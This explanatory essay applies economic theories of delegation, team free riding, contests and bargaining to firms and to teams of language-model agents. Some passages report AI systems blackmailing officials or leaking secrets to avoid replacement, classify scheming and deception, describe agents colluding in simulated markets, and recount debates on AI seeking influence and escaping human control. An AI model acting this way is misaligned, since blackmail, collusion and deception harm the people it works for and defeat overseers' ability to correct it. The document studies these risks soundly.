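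In this example, the competition changes who gets the money but not what work is done. In other cases, it can change the work too. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed the general case in *Common Agency* (1986), where several principals separately try to influence one delegate whose actions they can't see. They showed that the delegate takes the efficient action only if the principals, acting together, could have obtained the ideal action for what it would cost if they could see what the delegate did. Where hidden action would raise costs even for a united group, acting separately generally makes matters worse.

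Real principals also have to monitor the delegate. Each may leave that to the others (a form of free riding), or they may all check the same thing and waste effort. A delegate can also exploit disagreement between principals. When the US Congress and the White House press a government agency to pursue conflicting objectives, the agency can side with either of them from case to case, which makes it less accountable to both. Altman's position at OpenAI in 2023 was somewhat similar, since the board could fire him but the staff had enough power to undo the decision.

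### A supervisor who sides with the supervised

A principal can appoint a supervisor to address hidden action and hidden information, but the supervisor is also a delegate. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) examines the consequences by adding a supervisor between the principal and the delegate and allowing the supervisor and delegate to make a private deal.

The landlord in the earlier example pays 20 for every repair because she can't tell a simple fault from a serious one. She hires an inspector, who sometimes finds proof that a fault is simple. He can't forge this proof, but he can hide it. If he hands it over, the landlord pays the contractor only 10. The contractor would lose 10, so he is willing to pay the inspector up to 10 to keep quiet.

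The landlord can prevent this by rewarding the inspector for proof, but she has to match what the contractor would offer. A simple fault then costs her 10 for the repair and 10 for the inspector. The total is 20 again, so she gains nothing by hiring the inspector unless she can recover the reward by cutting his salary.

The principal does better if a bribe is worth less to the inspector than it costs the contractor. The contractor may have to offer favours rather than cash, and the inspector may value 10 worth of favours at only 5. A reward of 5 then keeps him honest, and she saves 5 on each simple fault he proves. A principal therefore has a reason to make private deals difficult, for example by moving inspectors around so that they never get to know a contractor well. Collusion can also be expensive in an organisation where nobody has ever taken a bribe, because the principal pays to prevent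 it.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply principal-agent theory to teams of AI agents and include collusion among the possible conflicts of interest. For example, a delegate may collude with an outsider against the principal, or with the principal against an outsider. They compare the supervisor agent to a local manager, and they warn that holding only the supervisor liable for harm would give nobody a reason to improve the sub-agents.

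A supervisor agent might also approve bad work without any private deal. If it runs on the same model as its sub-agents, it may miss the same faults they do. Tirole's remedy of rewarding the supervisor for reporting faults wouldn't help then, because it can't report faults it doesn't notice.

### Language-model teams as principals and delegates

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) makes the most direct case for applying the theory to teams of language models. It argues that, as in the salesman's story, sub-agents have information their supervisor lacks and may have goals that differ from the supervisor's. According to the paper, hidden information is harmless as long as the sub-agents' incentives are fully aligned and they report truthfully.

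They identify three sources of hidden information.

- **Limited context:** a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. What a sub-agent has read stays private unless it passes it on.
- **Opaque models:** a model's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters. Anyone with access can read the numbers, but it is very hard to work out what they make the model do.
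- **Unseen reasoning:** a sub-agent's explanation of a decision often comes after the fact, and the supervisor usually doesn't see the reasoning that led to it.

Rauba and colleagues argue that seeing everything would take a supervisor too much effort. If checking the work takes a human longer than doing it, they have no reason to delegate. An AI supervisor is limited by its context window. If five sub-agents each fill a window as large as the supervisor's, it can't read all their material at once, and models tend to lose track of information in long texts. The sales firm faced the same choice between paying for observation and going without it.

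There is a strong case that delegation among AI agents involves hidden information, since developers split work among sub-agents partly so that no one agent has to read everything. There is weaker evidence that the agents' goals diverge. Rauba and colleagues rely on experiments in simulated workplaces, where models from several developers blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Those experiments mostly concern a model deceiving humans, and Rauba and colleagues describe one model scheming against another as a forward-looking extension.

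When a team fails, the remedy depends on whether the cause was poor instructions or conflicting goals. A sub-agent might leave a security flaw out of its report because the instructions asked for a short summary, and a supervisor can fix that by asking for more detail. If the sub-agent left the flaw out to protect a goal of its own, it could distort the longer report too, so the supervisor would need an independent check. Both failures look the same in the finished work, so a bad result alone doesn't show that the team has a principal-agent problem in the full sense.

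Rauba and colleagues also use the theory to classify kinds of scheming, which they define as an AI system deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance a goal its principal doesn't share. A model that is already secretly working against its principal is a case of moral hazard. One that behaves well for now to win trust and gain more freedom later is a case of adverse selection, like a seller hiding a used car's faults. The comparison requires a moment when the two sides make their deal. Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be, but they suggest treating the model's public release as that moment.

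Their worked example, about an employee in a gold mine, overstates the bonus he needs. Hard work costs him 10 and raises the chance of finding gold from 1/3 to 2/3. They say he needs a bonus of 100. By the same reasoning as for the salesman, the bonus only has to be his cost divided by the increase in his chance of success, which is 10 ÷ (1/3) = 30. A find is worth 2,000 and a failure 500, so the employer would keep 1,480 on average with a bonus of 30, compared with about 1,433 with a bonus of 100. The correction doesn't affect their general point.

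A more serious objection is that language models may not respond to incentives as the theory requires. Rauba and colleagues answer that the assumption fits these agents better than it fits people, because developers explicitly train and deploy them to optimise an objective. But training a model with an objective doesn't guarantee that the finished model consistently pursues that objective or any other. Gabison and Xian note that an agent's behaviour can change when somebody rewords a request, and that developers generally don't build in rationality. They add that a principal who wants to realign an AI agent's incentives must either find out what motivates it or assume that it responds to the same incentives as people.

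According to the theory, a principal can reduce conflict by changing what the delegate earns from each result or by limiting what the delegate can do. A sub-agent in a language-model team normally earns nothing, so a bonus has no obvious counterpart, but limits are easy to impose. For example, a developer can block a sub-agent from a payment system whatever its goals are. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly concluded that restrictions on employees take the place of incentives when performance is hard to measure.

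### Delegates far more capable than their principals

The salesman understands his job better than the firm does, but not vastly better. In 2019 a dispute began over whether the theory still applies to an AI delegate that is far more capable than its principal. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described two ways in which AI might slowly go wrong. First, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure, so corporations, for example, might raise profits by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Second, AI systems might come to seek influence for its own sake, and humans could eventually lose control of them.

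The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear doesn't fit the large literature on principals and agents. Economists have found that many things make delegation harder, such as more hidden information, noisier results, and delegates who can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter delegates cause more trouble, other things being equal. The models usually assume perfectly rational delegates, and the losses are still modest. Hanson thought it plausible that agency rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. This holds in the salesman's case, where every sum in the first column of the table doubles if the contract is worth 240 and preparing costs 24, and the firm is still better off for hiring him.

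Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He wrote that it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing more capable people, and that those who think AI is different need to argue why.

Stuart Armstrong took up the example in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Richard III was supposed to protect the young Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that economists study delegation where strong institutions punish the worst abuses. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on whether institutions or rivals can restrain powerful AI systems.

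A list of deposed child rulers can't show how often such betrayals happen, as a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out. The useful comparison is between child rulers and adult ones. If both lost their thrones equally often, a wider gap in ability between ruler and adviser would not seem to matter much. This objection doesn't undermine Armstrong's argument about institutions, which depends only on the fact that such betrayals happen when nobody can punish them.

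Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous agency rents. He said it didn't, because ordinary rents could make AI systems collectively rich and influential. Humans would then hold a smaller share of influence over the future, or might lose a later conflict. Principal-agent models can estimate how much a delegate extracts, but they don't describe what it does with those gains. If a guard spends his wages on a gun and later shoots his employer, his agency rent is still only the amount he was overpaid.

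The models are even less informative about the fear that an AI system will achieve its goal in some disastrous way nobody foresaw, because nearly all of them assume that the principal knows every action open to the delegate. Suppose that the firm offers the salesman the bonus of 40, and that he can win the contract for certain by secretly promising the client a refund that will cost the firm 500. Making the promise costs him 1. He would gain 20 by preparing and 39 by promising the refund, so he promises it. Without a bonus, he would have had no reason to, so the firm's incentive has caused the disaster. This result is easy to derive once the model includes the extra action. Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, said economists may give cases like this little attention because the conclusion is so immediate. He warned against reading the literature as proof that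 such cases can't happen.

Modellers also can't use a model to find out whether such an action exists, because they choose which actions to include. For an AI system much cleverer than the people who employ it, whether such an action exists is the main thing people would want to know.

After an extensive search, which they did not describe in detail, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the delegate. They argued that models that assume perfect rationality on both sides, as Hanson's usually do, cannot be used to study a gap in ability. They also argued that small changes in the assumptions change the results a great deal, so findings about sales staff may not hold for anything else. Hanson objected that the same could be said of any theory. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their staff might do, so economists would have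 had good reason to model this unawareness if it explained many real failures.

Hanson is right that the literature does not support the idea that cleverness alone makes delegates dangerous. But it is only weak evidence against the idea, because economists have so rarely modelled the effect of a delegate's cleverness. The literature may still help to predict the rents AI delegates could extract from ordinary work. Carlier and Davidson expect these rents to be higher for complex tasks, which are hard to monitor, and competition among easily copied systems to lower them.

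The gap in ability is less of an obstacle in today's language-model teams, where the supervisor and its sub-agents may run on the same model. The supervisor can usually understand a sub-agent's work if it has enough room in its context to read it, and the developer can shut either down. These conditions are close to the ones economists had in mind, except that it is unclear whether the sub-agent has interests of its own.

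## How rivalry and free riding arise among equals

When a salesman works alone, his firm can learn something about his preparation from the result of his visit. When several people produce one result together, the firm learns less about each of them. Each person also bears the full burden of any extra effort but receives only part of the benefit. Equals may also come into conflict by competing for the same budget or promotion, or by drawing on a shared resource.

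### Sharing the output of a team

Suppose four partners split the output of their business equally. Output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs the partner who makes it e²/2. A partner who adds one unit of effort raises output by one unit but receives only a quarter of it. At effort e, the cost of a little more is e per unit, so each partner stops at 0.25, where that cost equals their share of the added output. The four partners' combined gain, after subtracting the cost of effort, would be greatest if each exerted an effort of 1.

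If four partners each put in an effort of 0.25, their output is 1 and the total cost of effort is 0.125, so their joint gain is 0.875, or about 0.22 each. If they each put in 1, output is 4 and the cost is 2, so the joint gain is 2, or 0.5 each. Every partner would prefer the second outcome, but a partner can get 0.78 by dropping back to 0.25 while the other three keep working at 1, which economists call free riding.

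Free riding gets worse as the team grows. In this example, new partners add nothing to total output, because the existing partners together cut their effort by as much as each newcomer contributes.

| Partners | Effort each | Total output | Joint gain | Best possible joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 | 50 |

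*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) proves that no way of dividing the money will solve the partners' free-riding problem if they can see only total output and always share out all of it. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on Holmstrom's article, fills in the proof.

If all four partners work at 1 and one cuts back to 0.9, that partner saves 0.095 in effort and output falls from 4 to 3.9. Nobody can tell who cut back, so to deter all four, the rule must reduce each partner's pay by at least 0.095 whenever output falls by 0.1, a total of at least 0.38. But a rule that distributes all output reduces total pay by only 0.1, so it can't deter all four. Border shows that the argument also covers rules under which pay jumps at some level of output.

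Partners have less reason to free ride if an outsider can withhold their output. Suppose a contract pays each partner 0.9 if output reaches 4 and nothing if it falls short, and the outsider keeps whatever is left. A partner who works at 1 gains 0.4 after the cost of effort, while one who slacks gets nothing. Holmstrom thought this gave firms with partly separate owners and workers an advantage over partnerships.

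The contract has problems of its own. A partner who expects the others to slack has no reason to work, since producing 4 alone would cost him 8. The outsider also has a reason to want the team to fail, because he keeps 0.4 if it hits its target but 3.9 if it just misses. He could pay one partner 1 to cut his output to 0.9, and both would come out ahead. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that this temptation can keep the scheme from being credible. They use it to explain why firms more often pay for active monitoring, even though a withholding contract would save the cost of supervisors.

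Holmstrom's result also depends on the partners' attitude to risk. Border's version assumes that they care only about their average pay, less the cost of effort. Rasmusen (1987) showed that cautious partners can sometimes reach the best output without an outsider. If output falls short, the contract penalises everyone except one partner, chosen at random, who collects what the others lose. Cautious partners dislike this risk so much that they keep working. Few firms seem likely to adopt such a contract, particularly where output can fall short through bad luck.

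### Competing for a fixed prize

Suppose four department heads want the same budget, worth 100 to whoever gets it. Each can spend staff time on presentations, forecasts and lunches with the finance director. In economist Gordon Tullock's contest model, each head's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. The mathematics is the same if headquarters divides the budget in proportion to spending.

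If one department spends x and its rivals spend Y in total, its expected gain from a prize V is:

xV/(x + Y) − x

Spending a little more pays as long as YV/(x + Y)² is greater than 1. When all n rivals are alike and none can gain by changing, each spends:

(n − 1)V/n²

When four departments compete for a prize of 100, each spends 18.75, for a total of 75. Each still has a one-in-four chance of winning, the same as if none of them had spent anything. With ten departments, total spending rises to 90.

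All four would gain from agreeing to spend only 1 each. But if three of them kept to this, the fourth could spend about 14 and have an 83% chance of winning, so such an agreement needs someone to enforce it.

People in laboratory experiments tend to spend even more than the formula predicts, according to Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) in *Experimental Research on Contests*. They credit the first experiment on Tullock's contest to Millner and Pratt (1989). In one version, pairs of rivals competed for a prize of 8. The formula predicts that each rival will spend 2, but they spent 2.24 on average, so a pair used up 56% of the prize instead of 50%. Researchers have suggested that people overspend because they make mistakes, enjoy winning for its own sake or want to beat their rival. When contestants are unequal, the weaker ones may give up, and the stronger ones can then try less hard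 too.

Some contests produce useful work. Corchón's *The theory of contests* distinguishes fights over something that already exists, such as a monopoly right, from contests whose entries are useful in themselves, such as research. Someone concerned with total welfare would stop many of the fights but might subsidise the research. A contest over budgets can be of either kind. Preparing a forecast may improve a department's plan, but lobbying the finance director probably won't.

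### Lobbying inside the firm

Economists call efforts to sway a decision-maker influence activities. An employee may spend working time collecting credentials or outside job offers to strengthen a case for promotion, and a division manager may lobby headquarters to fund a pet project. *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) made the cost of these activities part of the theory of why firms are organised as they are.

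In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls his first job, at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. The company wanted him to set up a large planning model to help top managers decide where to invest. Factory staff were suspicious and slow to hand over data, and they wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans enough money. After some months he concluded that the project was misguided, partly because he feared the factories would game it and partly because good data would have been hard to get anyway.

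His next idea was to make factories pay for their borrowing at a price set partly by an internal market. He calls this a failure, and he now thinks attempts to bring the market inside a firm are generally misguided. He doesn't report how much any factory distorted its figures, so his account illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it was.

Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, recommends giving managers less discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organisation. A firm could assign offices by length of service, for example, because lobbying can't change when someone joined. A fixed division of the budget would save the four departments the 75 they spend on competing.

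A fixed rule ignores anything the decision-maker might have learned. If one department has a much better project than the others, an equal split will underfund it. The rule is worth using only if choosing after a contest would have added less than 75 to the value of the budget. Headquarters can also keep the contest but make spending matter less. In Tullock's model, if a department's chance of winning depends on the square root of its spending, each department spends about 9.4 instead of 18.75. But this also makes the decision less responsive to useful work.

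### Getting ahead by holding others back

Firms often have a good reason to compare employees with one another. In a bad year for the whole market, all the sales staff sell less, and comparing them helps the firm separate effort from luck. Holmstrom (1982) concludes that "competition per se is worthless" and that competition between employees is useful only because it helps firms make this distinction.

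Rewarding people for outperforming their colleagues also gives them a reason to make those colleagues do worse. Suppose two salespeople compete for a bonus that goes to whoever sells more. One of them can spend an hour with her own customers and add 2 to her sales, or spend it hindering her colleague, perhaps by passing on messages late, and take 3 off his. Only the gap between their sales matters for the bonus, so hindering him helps her more. The firm then loses 3 sales when it could have gained 2.

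*Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) argues that firms should narrow the difference in pay between winners and losers when pay depends on comparisons between workers. It shows that some narrowing is efficient because it reduces uncooperative behaviour, although a smaller bonus also gives salespeople less reason to sell. Personnel managers often defend narrow pay differences as good for morale, but Lazear doubted this because the better workers may resent them.

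Bose, Pal and Sappington (2010), in *Equal Pay for Unequal Work*, argue for equal pay in some teams even when members differ in ability and contribute different amounts. In their model, members sabotage one another to get the team's owner to choose a pay scheme that suits them better. If the owner commits to paying everyone the same, members gain nothing from sabotage. But in a team like that of the four partners, equal shares bring back free riding.

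A firm can also compare people who cannot interfere with each other's work, such as sales staff in different cities. But their markets are less alike, so the comparison filters out less of the luck in their results.

Rivals may go easy on one another, since their ranking doesn't change if everyone slows down together. Language models may be capable of something similar. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments by Fish and colleagues (2024) and Lin and colleagues (2024) in which agents in simulated markets colluded or divided up the market without explicit instructions. A developer who relies on competition between AI agents to keep them in check can't assume that the agents will compete.

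Lazear's argument establishes a motive for sabotage, but it is harder to find out how many people act on it. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that researchers often can't collect data even on ordinary effort in promotion contests, and saboteurs have strong reason to hide what they do. Much of the research on contests therefore takes place in laboratories, where the experimenter can see each choice. But laboratory rivals are usually strangers, whereas someone who holds back a colleague's messages has to work with that colleague the next day.

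### Language models sharing a fishery

Free riders contribute too little to a shared good, and users of a common resource may take too much from it. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river that their factories pollute. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a simple version with a pool that holds up to 100 units. In each of up to 12 rounds, every agent privately chooses how much to take, and whatever remains doubles, up to that limit. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units.

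If five agents each take 10 units from a lake of 100, the remaining 50 double back to 100. They can do this for all 12 rounds and harvest 600 units in total. If one agent takes 20 in a single round, only 40 remain, and the lake recovers to 80. The group then has to take 20 less in the next round to restore it to 100. If all five share that cut equally, the agent that took 20 gains 10 and loses 4, while each of the others loses 4. If all five take 20 in the first round, they empty the lake and harvest only 100 units in total.

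Most groups in the original GovSim experiments failed to preserve the resource. The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rate may not hold for current ones. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much. An agent that empties the lake for this reason is acting against its own interest as well as the group's, so its behaviour is closer to confusion than to internal conflict.

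Some evidence supports this reading. When Willis and colleagues (2025), also cited in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had agents explicitly consider future consequences, the resource lasted better than when agents considered only the present. *Draining the Energy Commons* likewise treats overuse by groups of agents as a failure of coordination. To check whether sustainable use was possible, it calculates what a single planner would do.

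But foresight wouldn't remove the conflict. In the fishery example, the agent that took 20 still came out 6 ahead, and it could work that out in advance. Experiments can help separate a lack of foresight from opposed interests by changing what the agents know and whether they can talk. GovSim lets them negotiate between rounds, and some versions include a hint about what would happen if everyone took as much as the agent is about to take. *Theory of Scene* removes both the negotiation and the hint. The agents probably lacked foresight if the hint alone saves a fishery, but their interests were probably opposed if they need to make and enforce promises.

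*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds each team from a single model (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B or Llama-3.3-70B), so conflict within a team can't come from a stronger model exploiting a weaker one. It measures inequality and overuse as well as how long the fishery lasts, so a fishery that survives because one agent catches very little doesn't count as a complete success.

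The usual remedy for overuse is a limit on what each user may take, with a penalty for exceeding it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets the agents make such rules. Five agents fish, discuss possible rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can fine an agent for catching too much, move resources between agents or expel a member. In the harshest setting, the fishery can't support all five. The agents readily proposed rules that would save the group by removing someone, but almost never passed them. They did sometimes sacrifice others or themselves, while expressing ethical concern, and the experimenters could make them more or less willing to do so.

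An enforcer would solve the voting problem but might take the fish for itself. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* studies this risk in a simulation called SovSim, where one agent has a formal right to seize everything left in the shared pool. That agent resembles Eswaran and Kotwal's outsider, who can discipline a team only because he is allowed to keep what its members lose.

### Agents that manage the same network

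Automated agents in telephone and data networks can already come into conflict, because several may adjust the same equipment. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) classifies these conflicts and their remedies, but reports no experiments of its own. It is an Internet-Draft from June 2026, which means it is a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force and not a standard.

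Janz and colleagues argue that acting, rather than reasoning, exposes agents to conflict. An agent that only monitors the network and writes reports can cause a clash only if other agents act on those reports.

| Type of conflict | Example | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible demands | One agent wants a cell to carry less than 5 megabits a second, another more than 8 | Refuse a request or apply a priority rule |
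| Competing demands | One agent wants more bandwidth, another wants lower costs | Negotiate, set prices or weigh the goals |
| Order of action | Two agents change one device, and the result depends on who goes first | Make them take turns |
| Side effects | One agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and another's power saving cancels the benefit | Rehearse in a simulation or check afterwards |
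| Clash with a standing rule | An agent's plan breaks a setting that an engineer entered by hand | Let one take precedence, or restate the rule as a goal |

Competing demands, which include contests for limited capacity, are the most common type of conflict in operation. Side effects are the hardest type to deal with because nobody can find them by reading the agents' instructions.

Their main example is a network divided into slices, each reserved for one kind of service. When an operator increases one slice's capacity, a radio controller takes capacity from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second. The controller for the cables behind the radio masts needs seconds or minutes to catch up, and meanwhile a third program admits new users at the higher limit. The neighbouring slice briefly becomes too slow, although every program has done its job correctly. Most of this looks like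 a failure to coordinate, since the programs differ mainly in speed. But if the neighbouring slice never got its capacity back, its users would still be worse off, and the operator would have to decide whose service mattered more.

Janz and colleagues recommend combining several remedies. Fixed limits first rule out unsafe actions, and a decision method suited to the type of conflict then selects from the rest. The operator tests the selected action on a simulated copy of the network before applying it, and keeps a way to undo it. The simulation takes time and is only as reliable as its match to the real network. Central control becomes impractical when many agents have conflicting preferences, and a system that weighs goals against each other needs someone to choose the weights.

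Prices could let agents settle competing demands without a central controller. The draft by Janz and colleagues cites a preprint by Lovén and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the draft. The preprint finds that such a market can match the choices of a fully informed planner if the services being traded depend on each other in a simple, tree-like way. With more tangled dependencies, prices may never settle. The result covers only a single round of trading. In a second paper, Lovén and colleagues found that the result no longer holds once agents persist and learn, and that the market's operator starts to act strategically too. They concluded that watching for cheating doesn't discourage it, and that the rules have to remove the incentive to cheat, for example by binding the operator in advance or making it compete with other operators.

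## Why parts that could agree fail to: private information and weak promises

If the four departments had agreed to split their budget equally, they would have kept the 75 they spent competing for it. Open conflict is usually wasteful in this way, whether the parties are departments, litigants or armies. If both sides can foresee roughly how a fight will end, they can agree on that result in advance and share what they save by not fighting. Political scientists developed bargaining theory largely to explain why states sometimes go to war instead, and they found two main reasons. The parties may know different things and have reason to mislead each other, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

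### The bargaining range

Hendrycks explains the puzzle with a lawsuit. A customer trips in a shop and sues the owner for $40,000. She has a 60% chance of winning, and going to court costs each side $10,000. She can expect to gain 0.6 × 40,000 − 10,000 = $14,000 from a trial, while the owner can expect to lose 0.6 × 40,000 + 10,000 = $34,000. Any settlement between $14,000 and $34,000 leaves both better off than a trial. This bargaining range is $20,000 wide, which equals their combined court costs.

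Now suppose that they disagree about her chances. She thinks she has a 90% chance of winning, so she wants at least $26,000. He thinks she has a 30% chance, so he will pay at most $22,000. No settlement satisfies both. If she puts her chance at p and he puts it at q, they can settle only if:

40,000 × (p − q) ≤ 20,000

They can therefore still settle if their estimates differ by up to 50 percentage points. If a trial cost each side $15,000, the limit would be 75 points. The more each side would lose by fighting, the more room they have to agree. This may be why departments so often fail to settle minor disputes, because they lose almost nothing by taking a complaint to the chief executive.

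The customer and the owner could compare evidence, but each has a reason to mislead the other. Suppose only the owner knows how strong his case is. If his case is weak, the customer has a 70% chance of winning and he will pay up to $38,000 to settle. If it is strong, she has a 30% chance and he will pay up to $22,000. She thinks there is a 60% chance that his case is weak.

She could demand $22,000, which he would accept whether his case is strong or weak, or $38,000, which he would accept only if it is weak. If he refuses, she goes to court against a strong case and expects $2,000. The larger demand is worth 0.6 × 38,000 + 0.4 × 2,000 = $23,600 to her on average, so she makes it. They end up in court four times in ten, even though she judged the odds correctly.

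The owner can't prevent this by telling her that his case is strong, because he would say so anyway. Showing her a video of the accident would help. Once owners with good evidence show it, customers will assume that an owner who shows nothing has a weak case. Owners with fairly good evidence then have a reason to show theirs too, followed by owners with weaker evidence, in a process economists call unravelling.

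Disclosure can fail if the evidence also reveals something the party wants to keep secret. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives the example of a country that can prove its military strength only by revealing secret technology. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human capabilities.) Similarly, a department might be unable to prove that it can meet a deadline without revealing spare staff, whom headquarters would then take away.

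### Mistakes without any conflict

Private information can do damage even when everyone wants the same thing. In *Economic Theory of Teams*, Marschak and Radner studied decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but have to divide information among themselves.

Suppose two salespeople work for a small workshop. Each receives one offer a day, equally likely to be worth 12 or 6, and must accept or refuse it immediately. The first order of the day costs 4 to fill. A second requires overtime and costs 9.

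If they can compare offers, they accept both when both are 12, only the better one when the offers differ, and only one when both are 6. The workshop then earns 7.25 a day on average. If they can't talk, they do best by accepting every 12 and refusing every 6, which earns 6.75. The difference comes from days when both offers are 6, because both are refused and the workshop stands idle. A daily phone call is therefore worth making if it costs less than 0.5.

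This loss comes from a failure to coordinate, and better communication removes it. But as Groves pointed out, employees may also have their own goals. If the salespeople earned commission on their own orders, a salesman with an offer of 6 might claim it was 12 so that his colleague would refuse hers. The phone call would then be much less useful.

### How much a biased report can reveal

Some information can still get through when interests differ. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker who wants a different decision. Economists call this cheap talk, because the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it.

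In the standard case, the truth is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener chooses an action and wants it to equal θ, while the speaker wants it to equal θ + b, where b is a bias that both know about. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the one they wanted.

For example, suppose only a plant manager knows how much his plant's repairs will cost this year, which could be anything from 0 to 100. Head office wants to grant him exactly what he needs, and he wants 5 more, so b is 0.05. If head office believed his figures, he would add 5 to them. If it subtracted 5 to correct for this, he would add 10. Head office therefore can't believe any exact figure, but the manager can still credibly say that his needs are small, medium or large.

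Head office responds to each message by granting the midpoint of the range it covers. A manager whose needs fall on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, so the grant he wants has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. N ranges therefore fit between 0 and 1 only if:

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the manager can send at most three distinct messages. "Small" covers needs up to about 13, "medium" those from 13 to 47, and "large" everything above that. Head office grants about 7, 30 or 73 respectively. A manager who needs 40 would like 45, but calling his needs large would get him 73, so he truthfully calls them medium. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two ranges fail the condition, and head office learns nothing from his report.

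With three messages, the grant typically misses the plant's needs by about 13, compared with 29 if head office learned nothing. The manager dislikes these errors too. He would be better off if he could bind himself to report exact figures, even though he would then always get 5 less than he wanted. But head office has no reason to believe him when he promises to be exact.

Crawford and Sobel also showed that, under further assumptions, the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, corrected errors in the proof of one of the original theorems, which still holds.

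### Should head office or the divisions decide?

If managers distort their reports to head office, a firm might do better to let them make the decisions themselves. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, compared the two arrangements. In their model, a firm has two divisions, each serving a different market. A car maker might have one in the United States and one in Japan. Each division earns more if its design suits local tastes, but both save money if their designs are similar. Division 1's profit is:

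K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

K₁ is the most the division can earn, d₁ and d₂ are the two designs, and θ₁ is the design that would suit local customers best. The number δ measures how much coordination matters. Only the division's manager knows θ₁, and he cares more about his division's profit than about the other division's.

Under centralisation, both managers report to headquarters, which picks both designs to maximise total profit. Under decentralisation, the managers talk to each other and then each picks his own design. The managers exaggerate in both cases. If American customers want larger cars than average, the American manager expects headquarters to compromise too much, so he claims they want very large ones. Under decentralisation, he makes the same claim to his Japanese colleague, hoping to pull the Japanese design towards his own.

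Alonso and colleagues derive formulas for how much a manager would exaggerate if his listener believed him. The figures below are for a manager who gives his own division's profit three times as much weight as the other division's.

| Importance of coordination (δ) | Exaggeration to headquarters | Exaggeration to the other manager |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13% | 114% |
| 1 | 29% | 74% |
| 4 | 42% | 57% |
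| 20 | 48% | 51% |

A division manager always reports more honestly to headquarters than to the other division's manager, because headquarters cares about both divisions' profits equally. But as coordination becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to local tastes, so he exaggerates more to make up for it. He exaggerates less to the other manager, who has more reason to listen to him now that mismatched designs would be costly for both divisions.

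The advantage of headquarters therefore shrinks just when central control would seem most useful. Decentralisation keeps its advantage because each manager knows the local market exactly. With two similar divisions, decentralisation performs better than centralisation whenever the managers' interests are close enough, even if coordination is extremely important. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), a summary for managers, concludes that centralisation is best only when the divisions are very different or their managers are strongly biased.

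Alonso and colleagues point to General Motors, where Alfred Sloan set up a technical committee in 1923 so that engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas. The committee left each division's manager in control. But Alonso and colleagues also note that other firms, including Procter & Gamble, centralised when they needed more coordination. Such cases can't test the theory without a measure of how biased the managers were.

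The case for decentralisation also depends on headquarters being unable to make a binding promise about how it will use the reports. If it could, central control would always do at least as well. The firm could also remove the problem by paying managers to care equally about both divisions, so that it wouldn't matter who decided. But firms usually want managers to work hard for their own divisions, and the rewards that encourage this also bias managers towards those divisions.

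### Promises that nobody has a reason to keep

A deal can fail even if neither side is hiding information. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon called this a commitment problem, where both sides would gain from an agreement but at least one would later have a reason to break it.

Suppose only one team in a firm knows how to run an old billing system. The firm can't do without the team, so it pays them 30 a year more than they could earn elsewhere. If the team taught other staff to run the system, the firm would gain 50 a year from fewer breakdowns, but it could then replace the team. The firm offers to keep paying the extra 30 and to add 10 if the team teaches them. Both sides would be better off if the firm kept this promise. But once other staff have the skill, the firm can save 40 a year by breaking its promise. The team expects this and keeps the skill to itself.

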